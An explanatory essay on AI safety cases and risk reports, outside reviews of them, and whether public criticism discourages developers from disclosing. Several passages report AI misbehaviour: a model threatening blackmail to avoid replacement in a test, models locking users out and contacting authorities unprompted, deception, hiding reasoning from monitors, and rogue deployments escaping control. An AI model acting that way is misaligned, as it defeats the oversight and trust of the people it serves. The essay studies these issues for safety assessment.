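# Public criticism of AI safety cases: whether it discourages disclosure, and how to write critiques that are fair and useful

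## What safety cases are and why outsiders review them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and later spread to aerospace, car-making, health care and other fields where a failure can kill people. Since about 2024 the companies that build the most capable AI models have taken an interest in them too. Some now publish safety cases, or looser documents with a similar purpose, and outside researchers publish reviews of them. Much of this disclosure is voluntary, and some reviewers worry that a developer publicly criticized for what it disclosed may disclose less next time.

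Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies which system the case covers, who may use it and under what safeguards. The objectives define "safe enough". In their sketch for an AI model, this means a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths. The arguments and evidence must show that the system meets the objectives. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the system is considered unsafe until the argument is convincing. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides.

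AI developers also publish system cards and risk reports. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is released with a model and describes its tests, behaviour and safeguards. A risk report sets out the evidence for and against a risk and estimates its size, but does not have to prove safety. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) chose the term "risk report" for *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* because they wanted to describe the existing level of risk without implying that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had met a level fixed in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, with an overall assessment of the risk and an explanation of whether the benefits justify it.

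In practice the formats differ little. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the section on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developer did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, two of which have four sub-claims each. A reviewer can test these claims much as they would test a safety case.

### An invented example

Suppose a company wants its coding assistant, Heron, to write changes to the software behind a payment service. Its top claim is that Heron, used by the company's own engineers under today's review rules, is very unlikely to put a harmful change into the live software. Two sub-claims hold this up:

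- A human engineer reviews every change Heron writes before it goes live. The evidence is three months of logs, in which every change has a recorded approval.
- Reviewers catch harmful changes, even disguised ones. The evidence is a test in which staff told Heron to hide flaws in 60 changes, and reviewers caught all 60.

The argument connects them: a harmful change can only go live through review, and reviewers stop harmful changes, so harmful changes hardly ever go live.

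A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives the standard names for the three types, and Heron's case is open to all of them. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, an engineer may have pushed one of Heron's fixes live during an outage in April, through an emergency route that the logs do not cover. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. The reviewers in the test knew that flaws were coming and read with unusual care. A perfect score on only sixty trials is also compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with reviewers who miss one disguised flaw in twenty. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion may not follow even if the claims supporting it are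 true. Two changes may each be harmless alone but do damage together, and the engineers review changes one at a time.

A reviewer can also build doubts like these into a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a manifesto for a stricter way of building safety cases, uses the term more narrowly, for a full case that the top claim is false. Somebody who finds the emergency route has shown that the company has not established Heron's safety. That is enough to fault the case, because the burden of proof is on the company, but it falls well short of showing that Heron is dangerous. Headlines can easily blur this distinction, which makes the criticism much less fair.

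### Why a developer's own case needs outside challenge

The people who write a safety case are trying to support the system, which invites confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already believes. Heron's team thought to test its reviewers but not to ask about emergencies. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to counter the bias by searching for defeaters throughout the work and recording what they find. They also consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, though they usually arrive only when the case is nearly finished.

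A company can do some of the work of challenging its own safety case. Anthropic published its 2025 pilot report together with a critical review by an internal team whose job is to stress-test its alignment work. But an internal team has the same employer as the report's authors, and that employer has money and a release date at stake. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives confirmation bias and conflicting incentives as reasons for external review. Its reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, which one can hardly expect of the people who want to deploy it. Without such pressure, a safety case may turn into what safety engineers call "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion.

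Reviewers outside the company can still have a conflict of incentives. Anthropic therefore rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company and says they should not depend entirely on work from AI developers for their revenue and reputation. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. It takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access and free use of their models.

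METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) provides some evidence that outside challenge is useful. METR gave each fault a severity rating of minor, significant or critical, based on how much it mattered to the report's conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor faults. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in between. METR found no critical faults and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so the revisions improved the argument without changing its conclusion.

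Reviewing a safety case requires more judgement than auditing accounts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI welcomes risk reports as a gain in transparency but adds that they still rely largely on self-reporting. A reviewer therefore gives an expert judgement of evidence that the developer mostly gathered, and people can easily disagree in good faith about whether that judgement is fair.

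### Three kinds of outside review

External review, in the broad sense, is any assessment of a developer's safety argument by people outside the company. These reviewers differ a good deal in how much they see and whose argument they start from.

Reviewers with the least access read only the published document. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worked this way on a case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. It argues that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but there was little other contact. Anybody can do this kind of review, and it needs no confidentiality agreement. However, a reader without access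 often cannot tell whether the developer never did an analysis or did it and kept it private. For example, Barrett and colleagues would have expected hazard and risk analyses to accompany the case, but could say only that they had not seen any.

Invited review under confidentiality deals with part of that problem. The developer gives named reviewers controlled access to restricted evidence instead of publishing it. For the 2025 pilot, METR read unredacted drafts and internal test data, put questions in writing and interviewed staff. It could also judge the redactions, and found them reasonable on balance. Other invited reviews are more limited. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had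 a contractual right to block its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

An invited reviewer of this sort comments on the developer's argument, however deep the access, whereas an independent assessor starts with a question about risk and works out their own answer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests to assess whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against countermeasures.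 METR did not need a safety case from the companies to reach that conclusion. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although each could have withdrawn silently during the process.

Outside reviewers who form their own view may not be able to publish all the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The same project also produced an ordinary invited review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In that review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had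 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

All three kinds depend on something a developer can withhold, whether that is a public document, an invitation or continued cooperation.

### Where the worry comes from

Barrett and colleagues warn in their impact statement that publishing criticism of a safety case could have the unwanted effect of "discouraging AI developers from sharing their safety cases in the future". They therefore took care to make their critique constructive and ground it in evidence. They praise DeepMind for making its evaluations public, thank the company for publishing the case at all, and attribute the gaps they found to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone.

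The impact statement raises the risk that public criticism could discourage disclosure, but does not test it. It cites no developer that withdrew a document or removed detail from it after a bad review, and offers no evidence that a constructive tone prevents this. That isn't a flaw in a paper about how to conduct reviews, but it means the passage documents a concern among reviewers and is not evidence of how developers behave.

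METR's *Frontier Risk Report* acknowledges that METR's work relies on good relations with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions. In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. The reaction METR expected from developers changed what it did as a reviewer, but it is unknown whether they would have reacted badly.

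The feared result is usually called a chilling effect, in which developers disclose less, later or less plainly because they expect criticism to harm them. This concern combines two questions, whether criticism reduces disclosure and whether the manner of the criticism changes any such effect.

Criticism may discourage disclosure even when it is courteous, because a developer that fears regulators, customers or the press may care far more about the verdict than the tone. A reviewer could then protect disclosure only by softening the findings, which would defeat the purpose of the review. If criticism does not discourage disclosure, the case for careful and civil reviewing has to rest on other grounds, such as accuracy or the chance that the developer will act on the criticism. Being constructive may even conflict with being grounded in evidence, since a well-documented fault is harder to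 dismiss than a careless accusation and could harm the developer more.

The two questions also need different evidence. Researchers would have to compare what developers published after a critical review with what they would have published without it to learn whether criticism reduces disclosure. To learn whether its manner matters, they would need reviews with similar findings but different tones.

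## How criticism could make developers disclose less, or more

Criticism could change what developers publish because somebody at the company decides what to release, and that person can choose something between full openness and silence. For example, the company behind Heron, the invented coding assistant, could publish the whole safety case, including the 60 disguised flaws and an account of how it ran the test. It could instead publish a page saying that extensive internal testing supports the review process, or release Heron and publish nothing about its safety.

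### The developer's choice

Let b be the benefit a developer expects from publishing a document, p the probability that the document attracts damaging criticism, and c the harm that criticism would do to the developer. The expected value of publishing is then b − pc. Staying silent also harms the developer, for example by making customers suspicious. If that harm is s, the value of silence is −s. The developer chooses the option with the higher value. These are all the developer's own estimates, so an exaggerated fear of criticism affects the choice in the same way as a justified one.

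The numbers in this example are illustrative and in arbitrary units. A detailed document brings a benefit of 3 but has a 50 per cent chance of attracting criticism that does 10 units of harm, so its net value is 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −2. Publishing nothing does 1 unit of harm, for a net value of −1. A vague document brings a benefit of only 1, but it gives critics little to criticise, so the chance of the same harm falls to 10 per cent and the net value is 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0. The developer therefore publishes the vague document, and would rather publish nothing than publish the detailed one.

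Now suppose customers and regulators start to treat a missing document as a warning sign, which raises s to 3. Suppose also reviewers start to criticise vague documents as often as detailed ones, which raises p for a vague document to 0.5.

| Option | Payoff at first | Payoff after both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed document | 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −2 | 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −2 |
| Vague document | 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4 |
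| Silence | −1 | −3 |

Developers now do best by publishing the detailed document, because outsiders have changed how they treat developers who disclose little. Reviewers still criticise the detailed document exactly as often and as severely as before.

Neither change is enough alone. If only the penalty for silence rises, the developer still chooses the vague document, which has a payoff of 0. If reviewers get tougher on vague documents while the penalty for silence stays at 1, the developer stops publishing. Tougher reviews could therefore backfire, and reviewers have little say over whether customers and regulators punish silence.

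Reviewers might instead try to lower c by criticising more carefully. With the original numbers, the detailed document does better than the vague one only if c is below 5, so careful criticism would have to cut the damage by more than half. That is plausible if most of the damage comes from headlines that exaggerate the findings, but much less plausible if it comes from the findings themselves.

This model is limited because it uses the same p for a detailed document whether or not the system is safe, and it assumes a value for s. Economists have a theory of where the penalty for silence comes from, which they developed mainly for firms deciding what to tell customers and investors.

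### When silence counts as bad news

According to the unravelling argument in economics, almost everyone should disclose, because outsiders will think worse of those who stay silent. Smith's Stanford lecture *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. Outsiders will guess that the others average 2.9, the midpoint of the remaining range, so every student above 2.9 gains by revealing too. Once they do, the guess for silent students drops to 2.45, and more students have a reason to reveal their grades. This continues until outsiders assume that any silent student has the lowest possible grades.

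Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proved a general version and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. In Milgrom's model, a salesman knows several facts about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. He can conceal any of the facts and be as vague as he likes, but he cannot lie. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes the least favourable facts that fit the report. If Heron's makers wrote only that reviewers had caught most of the 60 flaws, such a reader would assume that the reviewers had caught 31.

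The salesman could always disclose everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is also right on average. If the buyer's estimates are never too low and are right on average, they can't be too high either, so the salesman gains nothing by hiding relevant facts.

The argument only works if disclosure places no burden on the salesman and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom points out that the second condition amounts to assuming that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". Readers of AI safety documents can rarely do that, and publishing does burden developers, so the argument doesn't rule out a chilling effect.

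#### When disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, showed in 1983 how a cost of disclosure stops the unravelling. In Smith's version of the model, a firm with news of value x must pay a fixed cost k to disclose it. The firm discloses only if x reaches a threshold T, where

T − k = E[x | x ≤ T].

The left side is what a firm at the threshold gets by disclosing. The right side is the average value of the firms that stay silent, which is what investors assume about any silent firm. In the student example, that average is (2 + T)/2, so T = 2 + 2k. If disclosing loses a student the equivalent of 0.3 grade points (k = 0.3), everyone below 2.6 stays silent. At k = 0.5, half the students stay silent, and at k = 1 nobody discloses.

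Outsiders also judge silence less harshly as it becomes more common. They rate a silent student 2.3 when the cost is 0.3, and 2.5 when it is 0.5, because better students have joined the silent group. A decline in disclosure could reinforce itself in the same way. If developers with fairly good safety cases stop publishing them, a missing safety case becomes weaker evidence of a problem, and the next developer loses less by staying silent.

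If the expected cost of criticism, pc, is treated as k, the model supports the reviewers' worry. However, the model makes k the same for good news and bad, which Smith mentions as a common objection. Sound criticism, by contrast, mostly lowers readers' opinion of a weak safety case to where it should have been, and the unravelling argument already accounts for that loss. k should therefore include only additional damage, such as the harm from an exaggerated headline. On this reading, careless criticism is a considerable risk to a developer with a strong case, but accurate criticism would do it little harm.

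Verrecchia later found that firms with more precise information have a lower threshold for disclosing it, because withholding it hurts them more (Richardson, 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*). Similarly, if outsiders knew that Heron's makers had run a test, the makers would find it harder to explain their silence about the results if the test had 6,000 flaws than if it had 60.

#### When there may be nothing to disclose

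Outsiders often don't know whether someone has information to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings. In the explanation Smith presents, some managers have no news and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can pass as having none. Suppose students' grades average 3.0 overall, but one student in five has no grades yet and nobody can tell which ones. By Smith's formula, students with averages below about 2.62 then keep quiet. If half the students have no grades, the threshold rises to about 2.83. It never reaches 3.0, so only below-average grades stay hidden.

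Many outside reviewers are in this position, including those who found no hazard analyses for DeepMind's scheming case. Readers cannot confidently hold a developer's silence about a test against it when the developer may never have run the test. It is much easier to hold silence against a developer that is known to have run it.

#### Inattentive and divided audiences

Readers also have limited time. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the least favourable one he reported.

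Real readers seem less shrewd. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Complex Disclosure* (2021), senders had to report their information truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose complex reports more than half the time. This helped them because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading those reports, perhaps because they were naive about the senders' motives or overconfident in their ability to understand the reports. A convoluted system card may escape criticism in the same way until a specialist decodes it, which is one reason p for vague documents can start so low.

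A developer also writes for several audiences at once. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that a firm may do best to say nothing when it is unsure what its audience wants. A finding that Heron can work unsupervised for a whole day might please an investor and alarm a regulator, so Heron's developer might reasonably hesitate to publish it, even without knowing whether it was good or bad news.

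Firms disclose more bad news than these models predict. Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who estimated that voluntary disclosure models cannot account for how often managers issue bad forecasts. The models assume that managers care only about the short-term share price, but managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for withholding news. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying what could raise or lower disclosure than for predicting how much disclosure there will be.

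### The forms a chill can take

A developer that wants to avoid criticism has subtler options than publishing nothing. Each leaves a different trace.

| Form of chill | What it might look like for Heron | Sign that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No document | The next version comes out without a safety case | A release lacks a document that earlier releases had |
| Late document | The safety case appears three months after launch | The gap between release and publication grows |
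| Weaker claims | "Very unlikely to put a harmful change into the live software" becomes "we have seen no harmful changes" | Successive documents contain softer claims and fewer numbers, though the developer still runs the same tests |
| More redaction | The company blacks out how staff disguised the 60 flaws | The share of withheld text grows, or a reviewer who has seen the original calls the redactions unjustified |
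| Tighter control of reviewers | The company demands a publication veto and stops letting reviewers interview staff | Reviewers report worse terms or narrower access than last time |

A missing document is the easiest sign to spot if the developer used to publish regularly. Lateness has to be measured from a consistent starting point. If Heron's makers used it internally for two months before selling it, a safety case published on launch day is on time for customers, but anyone worried about the payment service would count from the first internal use and consider it two months late.

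Weaker claims are harder to interpret, because a developer that claims less after a critical review may have learned that its evidence supports less. For example, if Heron's makers discovered the emergency route that bypasses review, they ought to stop saying that a human engineer reviews every change. If criticism were instead discouraging disclosure, the evidence would stay as strong as before but the claim would become too vague to test, and the developer might also leave out the number of trials.

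Counting blacked-out passages is a crude measure of how much a developer withholds, since the developer can also leave out a whole analysis without marking the omission. A reviewer with access to the internal version can judge both the redactions and the omissions, which is a good reason for invited reviews to comment on what the public cannot see. It is even harder for outsiders to see how a developer controls its reviewers, because a developer that quietly declines to invite anyone leaves no contract to compare.

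### Other reasons to publish less

Even an unmistakable fall in disclosure might have nothing to do with critics.

#### Trade secrets and release speed

Developers sometimes withhold good news. Smith notes that the effect of disclosure depends heavily on whether good news for one firm is also good news for its competitors. If it is, publishing helps those competitors, so firms tend to withhold it. This can apply to a safety technique that makes a model more reliable, because competitors can copy it. Trade secrecy can also prevent a reviewer from publishing the evidence it most wants to include, as happened in METR's assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic.

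*On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post that draws on conversations with current and former staff, calls withholding safety work for commercial gain "safety hoarding". It compares AI developers with self-driving car makers, whose employees told researchers they saw safety knowledge from crash data as a competitive edge. The post's author is confident that leading developers keep some safety research internal, but is much less confident about why, and thinks ordinary causes such as lack of time probably explain most of it.

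Writing a document that outsiders can check takes staff away from other work. A lead researcher at Anthropic told the author that teams there are generally very free to publish but weigh how useful it would be against the effort. When a company releases models in quick succession, the same people may have to finish one safety case while testing the next model. Safety cases are then likely to be late or thin, regardless of what reviewers wrote about the previous one.

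Fear of bad publicity appears in the staff accounts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, described pushback on several projects that would have drawn attention to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). A former policy researcher there found it much harder to publish work about a problem without offering a solution. But Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, said the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, though he said colleagues might feel more pressure than he does.

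The post also cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had grown wary of papers that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad beside rival products. An embargo can serve both purposes at once, and outsiders can see only the delay. These accounts make the mechanism behind the reviewers' worry believable, but they are few and conflicting, and they concern research papers in general, which are usually easier to postpone than the safety case for a model about to go on sale.

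#### Litigation and official demands for documents

Legal risk also gives developers reason to choose their words carefully, and that risk grew sharply in the autumn of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an investigation that summer and sent civil subpoenas to both companies on 14 October. Before the subpoenas, models that the companies had not yet released had broken into websites, and some had behaved deceptively or aggressively during tests.

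Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Such subpoenas help it gather evidence before possible litigation. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

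On 26 October the FTC went on to demand testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive practices, which include misleading users. Its lawyers can use marketing materials and incident records to compare what a company told the public with what it knew. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

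A cautious lawyer might remove every confident sentence from a safety case that an incident log could later contradict. They might also advise engineers to write less down, since a subpoena can reach unpublished documents. Either step would make it look as if criticism had discouraged disclosure, even though no reviewer had caused it.

The investigation could also have the opposite effect. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the investigation came amid scrutiny of security incidents that the public had not previously known about. A company might conclude that it should have disclosed such incidents sooner. In the payoff model, legal risk can raise both c, the cost of what a developer publishes, and s, the cost of what it withholds, and it is unclear which will rise more. It will be difficult to separate the effects of reviews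 and subpoenas by comparing safety documents from before and after October 2026.

### What encourages developers to disclose

Some of the strongest pressure to publish comes from inside the company. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished and that it should do more to publish it, as quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research*. Researchers who joined a company partly to make AI safer may leave or complain publicly if managers suppress their results, which gives managers a reason to allow publication. But some employees can push harder than others. Gao thought he was better placed than most to ignore resistance to publishing, and a safety case needs the cooperation of lawyers and product managers as well as researchers.

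Customers can reward disclosure. A bank considering Heron wants to know how often it breaks things, and may choose a competitor that gives an answer. If the bank asks for figures, this adds to b for a detailed document but hardly at all for a vague one. Customer demand gives developers less reason to publish evidence about catastrophic risks than about everyday failures. A catastrophe would harm everyone, including people who never bought the product, so an individual customer has only a small stake in whether its own supplier makes one slightly more likely.

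Regulators can penalize developers for staying silent in ways that customers cannot. Curi reported that in October 2026 a presidential task force that the FTC's chair helps lead announced an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately and fix them. Some disclosure laws go further and require companies to publish documents. But official demands do not always increase public disclosure. A company that must tell the government about an incident may see less reason to tell anyone else, particularly if it expects a subpoena to follow.

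Useful feedback, like METR's on the 2025 pilot report, is the one benefit that critics supply themselves. A reviewer who asks Heron's makers about emergency fixes could prevent an outage at the payment service that would harm the company far more than an embarrassing review. The company could get some of this feedback privately by showing the safety case to a few chosen experts, so the prospect of feedback is a stronger reason to invite reviewers than to publish. But publishing also reaches people the company would not have thought to ask, such as an engineer at another firm who has seen an emergency route go wrong. That engineer can help only if the document describes the review process in enough detail to show that it leaves out emergencies.

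## What developers did after being criticised

If criticism discourages disclosure, the effect should show in what developers published after an earlier disclosure drew criticism, and in how much they then let reviewers see. The longest record is for Anthropic, whose risk reports METR has reviewed repeatedly since 2025. There is much less evidence about other companies.

### The backlash over Claude Opus 4

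In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card that included some alarming test results. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the most famous one. Testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails, which showed that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When prompted to consider the long-term consequences, the model often threatened to expose the affair if the engineer went ahead with the replacement. The testers had designed the scenario to force a choice between accepting shutdown and manipulating someone.

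The system card also described how the model might act against its user. If the user was doing something egregiously wrong, and the model had command line access and had been given an instruction such as "take initiative", it would frequently lock the user out of systems or send evidence to journalists and the police. Anthropic wrote that earlier models had done this less readily, and advised customers to be careful with such instructions.

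News outlets ran headlines saying that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Users and rival developers were angrier about the whistleblowing, which they called "ratting" in posts on X that VentureBeat collected. One start-up founder wrote that he would never give the model access to his computer, and another asked Anthropic's staff in capital letters whether they had lost their minds.

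Part of the anger rested on a misunderstanding. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, had posted a short description of the behaviour that made it sound like something any customer might encounter. He deleted the post, saying that people were taking it out of context, and explained that the behaviour appeared only in tests with unusually free access and very unusual instructions. VentureBeat had described the behaviour as a "feature" and had to correct its article. But more careful criticism would have spared Anthropic only some of the damage, because a customer could reasonably dislike the finding even when it was carefully reported.

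These critics objected to the model's behaviour, and some distrusted the company that had reported it. They were not reviewing a safety case, so the episode is better evidence about the effects of bad publicity than about the effects of expert review.

Goldman thought Anthropic's openness would probably lead other companies to be less forthcoming, to avoid a similar backlash. Michael Gerstenhaber, a product lead at Anthropic, had told her before the launch that he hoped for the opposite, a "race to the top" in which Anthropic's example pressured its competitors.

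### Whether other companies became less open

OpenAI and Google had both disclosed less than their critics wanted before the backlash began. Goldman reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model and did not need one. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March, and an AI governance expert called the card "meager". If either company published a late or thin card after May 2025, it could have been continuing its earlier practice rather than reacting to the backlash.

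OpenAI continued to work with outside evaluators. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) links to METR's evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and to its review of the methods OpenAI used to assess gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. For the GPT-5 evaluation, METR used a checklist of assumptions that it needed OpenAI to confirm. METR wrote these documents, so they are better evidence that OpenAI gave METR access than of what OpenAI chose to publish. But OpenAI has also volunteered that two more of its models had escaped their tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

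Google DeepMind matters more to the reviewers' worry, because it published the safety case that Barrett and colleagues criticised, on scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best evidence of its later openness about scheming is that it took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The *Frontier Risk Report* is about rogue deployments, which are closely related to scheming. However, the exercise covered February and March 2026, so Google may have agreed to take part before it had seen much of the criticism. Giving METR access also differs from publishing an argument that anyone can criticise. A better test would be to compare the Gemini 2.5 Pro case with Google's scheming arguments for later models, and see whether the claims became vaguer or the missing hazard analyses appeared.

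Anthropic published much longer system cards after the backlash against it. Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview had 244 pages, according to *Overview*, a wiki about the document, and Anthropic published it without putting the model on general sale. Five months after deleting his post, Bowman was the first listed author of the pilot sabotage risk report.

The prediction was wrong about Anthropic, though Goldman had been writing about Anthropic's competitors. Little evidence supports it for OpenAI, and the evidence on Google is too limited to judge. Any of the three might have published still more without the backlash.

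### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

#### October 2025: the pilot report

METR's review of the pilot led Anthropic to disclose more. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning from the people monitoring it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

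METR also recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted evidence about how far Opus 4 differed from earlier models, and the final public version included more on this. Anthropic had the right to check METR's review for confidential material before publication, but it made no changes to the review and agreed to link to it.

#### February and March 2026: the Opus 4.6 report

By February 2026 Anthropic had committed to writing sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the one for Opus 4.6 on 11 February. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) gives the report's length as 53 pages. Anthropic again concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

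METR agreed with the conclusion but was more critical of the argument than it had been in October. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) sets out two major disagreements:

- Anthropic's tests for hidden bad goals might not be informative, because the model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual.
- Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR doubted would reliably catch worrying new abilities.

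In October, METR agreed or mostly agreed with every major claim it assessed. In March, it was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. It also said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR sent Anthropic a draft review of its risk report on 25 February and had a revised report by 3 March. The revisions led METR to drop two significant faults and six minor ones from its review. Six significant faults remained, compared with three in the final review of the pilot. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions of the report and recommended the review of the original, so the earlier faults remained public after Anthropic's revisions.

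Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some of the answers were unflattering. For example, it told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems. The model's true performance was probably lower than reported. METR said in its review that this was slightly reassuring about the model but slightly worrying about Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic did not veto the review's publication, although it could have.

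#### May 2026: an argument that did not support its conclusion

In February, Anthropic also published a broader risk report of just over 100 pages, which it describes as the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on whether AI could automate research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected mainly to how Anthropic had used another staff survey. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone.

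This is the harshest verdict in the sequence. Anthropic gave METR a private supplement while the review was under way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the supplement's contents, including an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster research, and the survey questions. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version of the report too.

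#### August 2026 and after

Anthropic's next full risk report, published in August, was 186 pages long (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). In it, Anthropic revealed a more capable model, "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. It also admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in models' capabilities (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

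Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. Anthropic published the model's three criticisms. This review is no substitute for an outside one, because the model was assessing its own maker's account of similar models, and its output included that caveat. Still, publishing the criticisms suggests that Anthropic was willing to give its critics something to quote.

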